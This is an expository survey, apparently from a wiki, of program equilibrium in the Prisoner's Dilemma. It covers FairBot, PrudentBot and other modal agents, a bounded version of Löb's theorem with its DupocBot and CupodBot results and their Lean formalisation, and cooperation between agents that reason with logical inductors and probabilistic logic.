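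PrudentBot also cooperates with its own copy. Against DefectBot it behaves as FairBot does, cooperating at world 0 and defecting afterwards, so each copy passes the other's second check. Its first check makes it unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is.

If the second check used PA instead of PA+1, world 0 would count, and FairBot cooperates with DefectBot there. The altered PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot from world 1 on, and FairBot would defect in return from world 2 on. Two altered PrudentBots would also defect against each other. Oesterheld explains that if PA were inconsistent, programs that cooperate when they find a proof would cooperate with everyone, even DefectBot. PA+1 can rule out this inconsistency, which PA cannot do.

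Using a still stronger proof system for the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 cooperates with DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1. The standard PrudentBot ignores only world 0, so it defects against this FairBot. A PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for its second check ignores both worlds and cooperates.

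### Why the second check needs a third party

Barasz and colleagues prove that no rank-0 agent, which looks only at how its opponent plays against it, can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. PrudentBot does both, so it has to refer to another agent, in this case DefectBot.

Let X be a rank-0 agent with formula φ, so that X cooperates with Z exactly when φ(Z(X) = C) holds. Suppose PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.

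1. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □[X(FairBot) = C] holds, by FairBot's definition.
2. PA proves X(FairBot) = C, so by necessitation it proves □[X(FairBot) = C]. It therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.
4. The input to φ is thus a provably true statement in both cases, and X does the same thing in both.
5. X cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot.

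FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with an agent that provably cooperates with FairBot, and a rank-0 agent has no other information to tell them apart. The theorem assumes that X's cooperation is provable, but this excludes no agent that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot defects against anyone whose cooperation it can't prove.

*Is there only one FairBot?* suggests that every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself might be FairBot under another description. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 also meets these conditions if PA+1 is sound, but it behaves differently. It cooperates with an agent that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent, while the ordinary FairBot defects against that agent.

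### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

According to Arbital, an ideal competitor should never be exploited, should reach mutual cooperation whenever possible, and should exploit its opponent whenever possible. No program can be the best choice against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Other programs can get 3 from this opponent, while X gets at most 1.

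That opponent recognises X's text, which a modal agent cannot do. But modal agents can also reward arbitrary behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. An agent that defects against DefectBot gets 1 there, the most any agent can get, but then it gets at most 1 from TrollBot. CooperateBot gets 0 from DefectBot and 2 from TrollBot. Barasz and colleagues note that for any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other.

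This applies to FairBot and PrudentBot too. PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against the opponents in the table, but it does worse against a variant of TrollBot that rewards agents for provably cooperating with CooperateBot. FairBot and this variant cooperate with each other, which gives FairBot 2, while PrudentBot and the variant both defect, which gives PrudentBot 1. Arbital's statement that PrudentBot dominates FairBot therefore doesn't hold for every opponent.

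JustBot does well against modal agents but can be exploited by other programs. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same test, so the two take the same action against every opponent. However, a program that cooperates only with opponents whose text exactly matches FairBot's will exploit JustBot. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, and the program defects. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents cannot tell FairBot and JustBot apart. A ranking based only on matches between modal agents would therefore give FairBot and JustBot the same score, even though only JustBot is exploitable.

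WaitFairBot has one version for each whole number K. It defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K. At each later world, it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated at every lower world numbered K or higher. Because of this delay, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

Barasz and colleagues left out their proof to save space, but the numbered worlds show why the claim is true. Suppose X defects against DefectBot at world n and every later world, and K is at least n. Up to world K, WaitFairBot behaves like DefectBot towards everyone, so X treats it like DefectBot and defects at world K. WaitFairBot's condition has then failed permanently, so it defects at every later world. An agent could use a stronger proof system to wait longer, but some K will still be too large unless the agent never stops cooperating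 with DefectBot, in which case DefectBot would exploit it.

Barasz and colleagues reply that PrudentBot may be "good enough" against the agents one might expect to meet. These include agents that act without predicting anyone, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that act sensibly on predictions, like FairBot and PrudentBot. In their view, nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. This is plausible for TrollBot, whose rewards serve no purpose of its own in the game, but it is a judgement about which agents exist and not a theorem. It also doesn't cover every failure, because the standard PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that uses PA+1, and such a FairBot is hardly a strange opponent. Barasz and colleagues left open whether a useful definition of "best" exists for modal agents, and a later commenter on the Arbital entry judges that the evidence points against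 one.

### Games with several good outcomes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for an agent to try to prove, but many games have no such obvious outcome. Barasz and colleagues observe that when the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot play each other, they turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem but do not help solve it.

For example, suppose two players both gain if they both go left or both go right, and get nothing otherwise. One counterpart of FairBot goes left if it can prove that its opponent goes left. Otherwise, it goes right if it can prove that its opponent goes right, and stays where it is if it can prove neither. If both agents try the same direction first, they both go that way at every world. But suppose Row tries left first and Column tries right first. At world 0, Row goes left and Column goes right. At world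 1, each can "prove" only what the other did at world 0, so they swap directions. From world 2 on, neither agent has gone the same way at every earlier world, so both searches fail and both agents stay put.

Both agents want to coordinate and each can read the other's code, yet they fail because their authors listed two equally good outcomes in different orders. (Cooperative oracles, a later model, choose among the consistent outcomes by Pareto-optimality.)

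Mennen extended modal agents to arbitrary games by giving each agent one formula per action, with exactly one formula true at a time. In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match while the second wins if they differ. For ordinary players, it is a Nash equilibrium for each to toss a coin. If the players instead submit modal agents, there is no equilibrium, even when they choose their agents at random. Every modal agent's action settles at some world, so for any finite set of opponents there is an agent that waits until all of them have settled and then plays the winning reply. A random choice among modal agents always puts nearly all its probability on some finite set, so each player can win almost every time against any fixed strategy of the other. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win almost every time, which is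 impossible. An equilibrium does exist if the agents themselves can toss coins.

Mennen also changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that defecting against a cooperator pays 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium with 2 each, but the players would do better by taking turns being exploited. Players who randomise independently can average at most about 3.29 each, by cooperating with probability 4/7. They can average 5 each if each player picks at random between two suitable modal agents and the combination determines who exploits whom. This is much like the joint coin toss of Kalai and colleagues.

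The simplest version of this plan is not an equilibrium, since a player could switch to DefectBot and exploit both of the other player's agents. Mennen found an equilibrium in which each player gets 5, but the players have to draw from infinite series of agents with no upper limit on rank. If one player's agents had a highest rank, the other player could single out an agent of that rank and defect against it instead of being exploited. With a limit on rank, no equilibrium of deterministic modal agents in this game gives either player more than 2.

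Games with three players add a further difficulty. Three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. For any division, some pair can do better by agreeing to take the other pirate's share, and Mennen finds that using modal agents does not prevent this.

If the agents can randomise their own actions, every game has an equilibrium, but Mennen left open whether every game then has a Pareto-optimal one. Mennen had hoped the answer would show whether the approach was "just a one-act pony" that works only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mennen found it plausible that Pareto-optimal equilibria always exist but sometimes need agents of unlimited rank, and was unsure how to interpret that result.

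## Cooperation with limited proof length

The numbered worlds show what FairBot and PrudentBot do, but nobody can run either program. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and it can never establish this by checking texts one at a time, because the next text might be the proof.

DupocBot(k), the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, finishes its search because it checks only texts of at most k symbols. The limit counts symbols instead of lines because a single line could be too long for any computer to store. The limit must also be large enough to fit the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few to prove even that DefectBot defects, while a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough.

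It is harder to see why two DupocBots would still cooperate. Each needs a proof of at most k symbols about a program that itself searches through every text of at most k symbols. A proof that wrote out this search step by step would be far longer than k. Löb's argument doesn't require writing out the search, but it uses the fact that a proof of φ guarantees a proof of □φ, and that second proof can be any length when there is no limit. Now that the length of each step matters, the whole argument might need more than k symbols.

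### The bounded version of Löb's theorem

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch 2016) proved that the argument fits when k is large. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch 2019). The result applies to PA and similar systems, as long as they use binary numerals and allow abbreviations.

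Let p(k) be a statement about a whole number k, and let f(k) be a limit that a program can compute from k. The theorem has two conditions:

1. PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) holds.
2. As k grows, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c log k), whatever the constant c.

If both are met, there is a threshold above which PA proves p(k) for every k.

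If φ has a proof of n symbols, PA can prove that such a proof exists using at most E(n) symbols. Critch expects E(n) to grow in proportion to n in real proof software. In that case, f(k) only has to outgrow every multiple of log k, which f(k) = k does. The logarithm appears because writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits. One million, for example, takes 20.

The proof follows Löb's and keeps track of lengths. It uses a smaller limit g(k), which grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The self-referring sentence ψ(k) is now equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". PA can carry out the following argument for all large k at once:

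1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Then PA can prove that it has one, in at most E(g(k)) symbols.
2. Together with the equivalence, these two proofs give a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)), plus some multiple of log k, which is less than f(k).
3. By the first condition, p(k) holds.
4. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k) holds. This is what ψ(k) is equivalent to, so PA has proved ψ(k).
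5. Lines 1 to 4 are a single proof of fixed length that covers every large k. Adding a line that fills in a particular k gives a proof of ψ(k) whose length grows only as log k, so it is shorter than g(k).
6. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and by line 4, p(k) holds.

Suppose f(k) = k, k is one million, and checking a proof takes no more symbols than the proof itself. Critch's suggested g(k) is then about 4,500. The proof in line 2 has about 9,000 symbols plus some multiple of 20, well under the limit of a million.

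To apply the theorem to DupocBot, let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy, and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. PA can prove this for every k from the program's definition, so the first condition holds. DupocBot(k) therefore cooperates with its copy for every k above some threshold. The proof of p(k) is much shorter than k symbols, because it is a fixed text that covers all large k, plus a line or so to fill in the digits of k.

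Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different limits. A proof about an opponent has to refer to the opponent's code, so each program gets a basic limit plus an allowance G that grows with the length of that code. A program is "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within this total, that its opponent cooperates. Two G-fair programs cooperate if both basic limits are high enough. If E(n) is proportional to n, an allowance of seven times the square of the code's length is enough. But the opponent's cooperation must be easy to verify. Critch and colleagues note that DupocBot won't cooperate with an opponent made of "spaghetti code" that it cannot analyse within its limit.

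In one of Critch's examples, two such programs run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Each finishes its proof about the other before the other prints anything, so neither printed answer causes the other. Neither program could gain 1 by printing D instead, because a program that printed D would be a different program, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates. As in acausal trade, each side benefits from a choice that has no effect on the other, though here each program has the other's code.

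### How large k must be, and what the search costs

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Critch and colleagues list calculating such thresholds as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues prove many outcomes "for all sufficiently large k" without computing how large k must be. For some of these they rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that a proof exists but not how long it is.

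Critch and colleagues assumed that E(n) is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a theorem by proving that, for their own proof system, E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded theorem, because k eventually outgrows (log k)¹⁶. Ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower than this bound implies.

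The search is also extremely slow. Critch and colleagues describe a program that goes through all texts in alphabetical order, using an alphabet of 100 characters. Even with a limit of 50 characters, it would have 10¹⁰⁰ texts to check. They point out that the search order does not affect the theorem. If both programs try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that, with a well-organised search, two DupocBots could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer.

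This shortcut works best when the programmers already know roughly what the opponent's code looks like, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility. It also helps only when a proof exists. Against a defector, DupocBot must check every text before it gives up, unless it also stops on finding a proof that the opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues consider the full search impractical, so they prove what their programs would do instead of running them.

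### Cooperating by default, and cooperating on a condition

CupodBot(k) cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Although it seems more generous than DupocBot(k), two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large. This follows from the bounded theorem if p(k) is the statement that CupodBot(k) defects against its copy. When k is too small for any proof, they cooperate. Being able to reason further about each other therefore lowers their payoffs from 2 to 1, while it raises the payoffs of two DupocBots from 1 to 2.

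Critch and colleagues also consider a program that requires a weaker guarantee. CIMCIC, short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that if CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent does too. When k is large, CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot and with another CIMCIC, even though two CIMCICs each make their cooperation conditional on the other's. In both matches, a proof that both programs cooperate needs only a few more lines to become the proof that each program is looking for. Setting f(k) to half of k leaves room for those lines, and the bounded theorem then implies that both programs cooperate.

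CIMCIC is unexploitable. If it cooperates, it has proved the implication, so if the proof system is sound, the opponent cooperates as well. A sound system also contains no proof within the limit that establishes the implication by showing that CIMCIC will defect. Such a proof might seem possible because "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, but finding it would make CIMCIC cooperate, so the proof would be wrong.

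These results don't require the programs to be deterministic. Another version of DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least one half, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, that lower bound is 0.8, and the probability is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

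### Swapping the two actions

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they left the question open. The two programs' rules are mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it would have to be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument because both programs use the same proof checker, and swapping C and D in their rules doesn't swap them inside the checker. A proof about one program might therefore fit within the length limit while the mirror-image proof about the other does not.

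Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 by choosing a proof system with the symmetry built in. Their system, S, is PA with two extra constants, one for each action. An added axiom, stated in both orders, makes one constant 0 and the other 1, without settling which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. The argument then has four steps:

1. Swap the two constants throughout any proof in S. The axioms of PA don't mention them, the added axiom turns into its other version, and every logical step is still valid. The result is a proof of the swapped statement, with exactly the same length.
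2. Swap C and D throughout DupocBot's code, including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CupodBot.
3. Swap the actions in both programs in a match. By step 1, each search succeeds or fails as before, so each program takes the opposite action. Swapping DupocBot against CupodBot gives the same match with the seats exchanged, so the two programs must take opposite actions.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

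Step 3 needs care because programs appear inside S as code numbers, and swapping two constants doesn't change an ordinary numeral. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by a formula containing the constants, so the swap turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

The result holds for every k. With the standard payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. However, the result is about S, and the argument does not carry over directly to a proof system that treats the two actions differently.

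Duclaux and colleagues also refute an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled "easy", which stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Against any given opponent, it defects when k is large enough. The implication "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is true whenever DIMCID defects, so a proof that DIMCID defects is almost a proof of the implication, which would make DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID therefore defects. CIMCIC avoids this because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate. The result also implies that DupocBot and DIMCID both defect when they meet, which settles another of the open problems.

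| Program | Rule | Two copies, large k |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | Cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot | Defect if there is a proof that the opponent defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Both defect |

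A paper about how badly intuition handles these programs gave a wrong answer to an easy exercise, which is a good reason to check such proofs by computer. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the definitions, theorem statements and overall design of a Lean formalisation, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. In about two months, they produced roughly 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean checks every proof, so correctness doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. Readers still have to trust an existing library of mathematical logic and ten new definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays. About 96,000 of the lines establish the degree-16 bound on E, a step that earlier work had covered with an assumption.

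The formalisation covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against a copy of itself. It settles 69 of them. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

### Proving that a search fails

In all nine cases, one program's action depends on a search that fails. Suppose an opponent cooperates only because it has searched all texts of up to k symbols and found no proof. To cooperate, DupocBot(k) then needs a proof that this search fails, and that proof must also fit within k symbols.

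Duclaux and colleagues show that this is not always possible, using a program called AntiBot. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. So the statement "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A longer proof does exist, because one can write out the whole failed search.

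The difficulty that AntiBot was designed to cause also arises with simpler programs. CupodTrollBot cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof that the opponent's code is CupodBot's. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot also cooperates if it can prove within its length limit that the search fails. Otherwise it defects and exploits CupodTrollBot.

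The answer depends on how hard it is for a system to prove its own consistency up to a given length. A contradiction proves everything, so if S contained a contradiction shorter than about k symbols, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails is therefore nearly a proof that S has no contradiction of that length. Con(n) is the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S can prove Con(n) for each particular n, even though it cannot prove its own consistency outright. Duclaux and colleagues use the name "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

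Existing results don't settle it. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, explains that this argument uses the sentence "I have no proof of at most n symbols", which closely resembles AntiBot. Pudlák had shown in the 1980s that PA and many other systems have proofs of Con(n) whose length is at most polynomial in n. A system can prove Con(n) without going through all the texts because short proofs contain only formulas of limited complexity. It can define truth for those formulas and show that no contradiction among them is true.

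Pudlák gives tighter bounds for proofs that may name an object and reuse the name. The lower bound is then about n/log² n, and systems with finitely many axioms have an upper bound proportional to n. Even these bounds would not decide DupocBot's match, because a proof of 10n symbols satisfies both and is still too long. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (April 2026) gives the same general bounds, with n^ε as the lower bound and a polynomial as the upper. Duclaux and colleagues still described the problem as open in November.

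A DupocBot with a sufficiently higher limit than CupodTrollBot's should be able to prove that the search fails, since a polynomial number of symbols is enough for the proof. This would help only one side, because two players cannot both have the higher limit.

The problem matters most for PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one. Like the original, the bounded version exploits CooperateBot. But against DupocBot or a copy of itself, it has to prove that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which means proving that the opponent's proof search would fail. Both programs cooperate if a short enough proof exists and defect otherwise.

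The original PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by using PA+1 for its second check, and the same remedy may work here. Pudlák notes that if one system proves another consistent, it can prove each statement Con(n) about the other in a number of symbols that grows only as log n. Duclaux and colleagues give all their programs the same system, so their programs cannot use this remedy.

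## Cooperation under probabilistic beliefs about logic

DupocBot defects if the shortest proof that its opponent cooperates is one symbol over its length limit, however strong the other evidence. Real predictors seldom have a proof. Someone reading unfamiliar code might think it will probably cooperate because a thousand similar programs did. Levine notes that an agent in this position needs degrees of confidence instead of a yes or no.

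Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it thinks its opponent is more than 90% likely to cooperate. It can now be exploited, but if its estimates are accurate, its payoff averages more than 1.8 in the matches where it cooperates, compared with 1 for mutual defection. But the opponent may be making the same kind of estimate about the agent, so the regress of prediction returns in probabilistic form.

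### Beliefs as market prices

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what a known program will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to the output of a program that halts, because the output follows from the program's code.

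Their alternative treats beliefs as prices in a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices, and a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved statements. A trader is a rule that turns the day's prices into orders to buy and sell.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a logical inductor as a computable sequence of market prices that no efficient trader exploits. A trader is efficient if it computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A value or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that is consistent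 with the list of sentences proved so far.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist. For any single trader, there are prices at which it places no orders. Each day, their algorithm adds more traders to a combined "supertrader" and posts prices at which the supertrader places no orders.

A logical inductor can therefore recognise a pattern long before it has the proofs. If a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if its proof takes far longer than n days to appear. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited money by buying the underpriced shares and waiting for the proofs. For example, the nth theorem might be "program n cooperates", for a family of programs that all cooperate.

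Probabilistic beliefs about logic would help where a bounded proof search might not find a proof. DupocBot's action against CupodTrollBot depends on how short a proof of Con(n) can be, which is an unsolved question. Con(n) states that no contradiction has a short proof. But every Con(n) is a theorem, so a logical inductor's price for Con(n) on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

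The market can price statements that refer to its own prices. Suppose an opponent cooperates exactly when the agent's price for "this opponent cooperates" is below 70 cents. Confidently predicting either cooperation or defection would make the prediction false. Over a series of such opponents, the price approaches 70 cents.

All these guarantees concern the long run, and the known bounds on how quickly they take effect are poor. The guarantees don't determine how accurate the price will be in any particular match. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

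### Why Löb's argument fails for high probability

To adapt FairBot's reasoning to probabilities, we can read □x as "x has a probability above 0.9". Löb's proof relies on distributivity, the rule that □(a → b) and □a together give □b. This rule fails for probabilities because if "a implies b" and a are each just over 90% likely, each could be false almost 10% of the time, so b is only guaranteed to be more than 80% likely. Abram Demski calculates in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that for a general threshold c, b is only guaranteed a probability above 2c − 1.

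Löb's proof uses the rule in its third line, and from there it can establish only that φ is more than 80% likely. The theorem assumes that φ holds if it is more than 90% likely, so the proof cannot reach its conclusion.

Löb's theorem limits how far PA can trust its own proofs, but a logical inductor can trust its own future opinions much more. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give φ a probability above p, it would now give φ a probability of at least p. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly to handle self-referential sentences. However, two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so agents who reason with probabilities need another way to reach cooperation.

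### Payor's lemma with probabilities

The proof of Payor's lemma, which derives x from □(□x → x) → x, uses distributivity only once, to get from x → (□x → x) to □x → □(□x → x). Demski noticed that this step still holds when □ means that a statement's probability is above a threshold. Since x → (□x → x) is a theorem, it has probability 1, so □x → x is at least as likely as x. If the probability of x is above the threshold, so is the probability of □x → x.

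The probabilistic proof needs two assumptions. If a statement is provable, it must also be provable that its probability is 1. And if a → b is provable, it must be provable that b is at least as probable as a. The lemma follows from these assumptions. They are consistent, since assigning probability 1 to everything satisfies them, but that assignment would be useless. Demski left open whether they are consistent with the other ordinary rules of probability.

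*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* proposed an answer, using a probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano and others had developed. That logic has a reflection principle: if the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Kumar applied the logic to three players, each with its own threshold for cooperating, say 60%, 70% and 90%. Each player cooperates if it gives a probability above its own threshold to the statement "if it is more than 90% likely that we all cooperate, then we all do", where 90% is the highest of the three thresholds. By the logic's version of Payor's Lemma, all three cooperate.

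However, Kumar's proof treats "has probability 1" and "is provable" as equivalent, and Demski gave a counterexample in a comment. Let L be the sentence "L has probability below 1". If L had probability below 1, the reflection principle would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself. So L must have probability 1, and L is therefore false. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" but stood by some of its core intuitions.

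Let x be "everyone cooperates". A weaker result holds in Christiano's logic if all the players share the same probabilities and □(□x → x) → x has probability 1.

1. If x is below the threshold, □x is false with probability 1. Then "□x → x" has probability 1, so □(□x → x) does too, and therefore so does x. This contradicts the assumption that x is below the threshold.
2. If x is above the threshold, so is "□x → x", because it is at least as likely as x. Then □(□x → x) has probability 1, and so does x.

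Unless x lies exactly on the threshold, then, the players are certain that everyone cooperates. This certainty does not prove that everyone does, because a false sentence can have probability 1, as L does.

Christiano's logic is also a poor model of an uncertain predictor. No computer can calculate its probabilities, and it gives every provable statement probability 1. *Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles*, an unpolished draft, acknowledges that the logic expresses uncertainty only about statements that no proof can settle. The logic is therefore never uncertain about what an ordinary halting program does. The draft suggests using reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs' output probabilities, but its claim that they would produce the same cooperation is a conjecture.

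In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Demski still favours Payor's lemma as a basis for reasoning with probabilities, because the success of Löb-based cooperation can depend on whether an agent uses PA or PA+1, even though an agent confident in both should hardly care which it uses. But Demski had not found a general decision procedure based on the lemma. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page, last edited in May 2026, says only that the lemma "possibly" has a probabilistic version.

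### How exploration spoils cooperation

A logical inductor supplies beliefs but doesn't choose actions. The obvious way to choose one is to use the inductor's current prices to calculate the expected payoff conditional on each action, then take the action with the highest expected payoff. This can fail even when there is no other player.

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and relies on a logical inductor's beliefs to choose. With some logical inductors, it takes the $5 forever. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, which voids the bet, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet the next day.

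The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent takes each action on at least a small, pseudorandomly chosen fraction of occasions. The trader then loses its bets, and the agent learns to take the $10 almost every time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same remedy can destroy cooperation. Suppose Column cooperates when it expects Row to cooperate, but is no better than Row at predicting when Row will explore. Row then sees these payoffs:

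| | Row's payoff from cooperating | Row's payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Row usually cooperates, so Column cooperates | 2 | 3, when exploring |
| Row usually defects, so Column defects | 0, when exploring | 1 |

Either way, defecting appears to earn Row 1 more. Row learns to defect, Column learns to expect it, and both end up with 1. The numbers are the same as in the dominance argument because Row's evidence about its rarer action comes only from days when Column predicted wrongly.

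If Column is powerful enough to foresee Row's exploration, Row gets 2 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, so it learns to cooperate. But two players cannot each have this predictive advantage over the other.

### Convergence to correlated equilibria

Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, makes a more general argument in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria Kinda*. In a correlated equilibrium, it is as if a mediator told each player privately what to do and nobody could gain by disobeying. Appel considers logical-inductor agents that play the same game repeatedly and explore less and less often, and adapts a 1997 proof about players who learn from past play:

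1. Take the days on which a player chose some action, and group them by what the player predicted the others would do. On nearly all of these days, the action looked best given the prediction.
2. Logical inductors are well calibrated in the long run, so within each group the others' actual behaviour comes to match the prediction.
3. The action is therefore a best reply to what the others actually did in each group, and so to their average behaviour over all the days when the player chose it.
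4. If this holds for every player and every action they keep using, the long-run frequencies form a correlated equilibrium.

The argument needs an assumption that Appel calls "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit, a player learns nothing from its own choice about what the others will do. Without this assumption, an action could look best only because it was evidence about what the others would do, and step 3 would fail.

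In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate always gains 1 by defecting. The assumption also excludes the case that matters most for acausal trade, where an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

Appel shows that the assumption can fail when one player is much stronger. Suppose Row wins if the two players' coins show different faces, and Column can predict everything Row does except its exploration. Row also gets a tiny payoff if both coins show heads. Because Row can almost never fool Column, it plays heads nearly every time, although in equilibrium it would play each face about half the time. Appel expects the assumption to hold between players of similar strength. A commenter asked whether the assumption provably holds in any non-trivial case, such as between perfectly symmetric players, and Appel's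 argument doesn't include such a proof.

Appel also sketches how two agents might reach a correlated equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, but the worst outcome is for both to go straight. Suppose rich traders in one agent's market make swerving look bad on even days, and traders in the other's do the same on odd days. Each agent learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. This pattern probably continues after the traders lose their money, since an agent that explores by going straight on one of the other's days crashes. Appel says this is unproven but seems very plausible.

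### Single matches as part of a series

Agents that reason inductively may be able to recover cooperation. Such an agent predicts a match by looking at similar ones, including the same match between versions of the players that had less time to think. A one-shot game is then in effect one round of an iterated game, and the players could use something like tit for tat. For example, an agent with n days to think could cooperate if its opponent's (n − 1)-day version cooperated.

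The agents in Appel's argument learn from the whole series, but each maximises only its own payoff in the current match and ignores what later versions will learn from its choice. If every version reasons this way, they all get 1 when they could have had 2. Treating the game as iterated doesn't guarantee cooperation, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer prove that two learning agents of a different kind can learn to cooperate in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where standard methods such as regret learning always converge to defection. The agents play repeatedly, but the result does not depend on the threat of punishment. They also prove that each agent's long-run average payoff is at least what it could guarantee itself, which is 1 with the standard payoffs. Mutual defection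 meets that condition too, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not guarantee it.

### Acting on earlier beliefs

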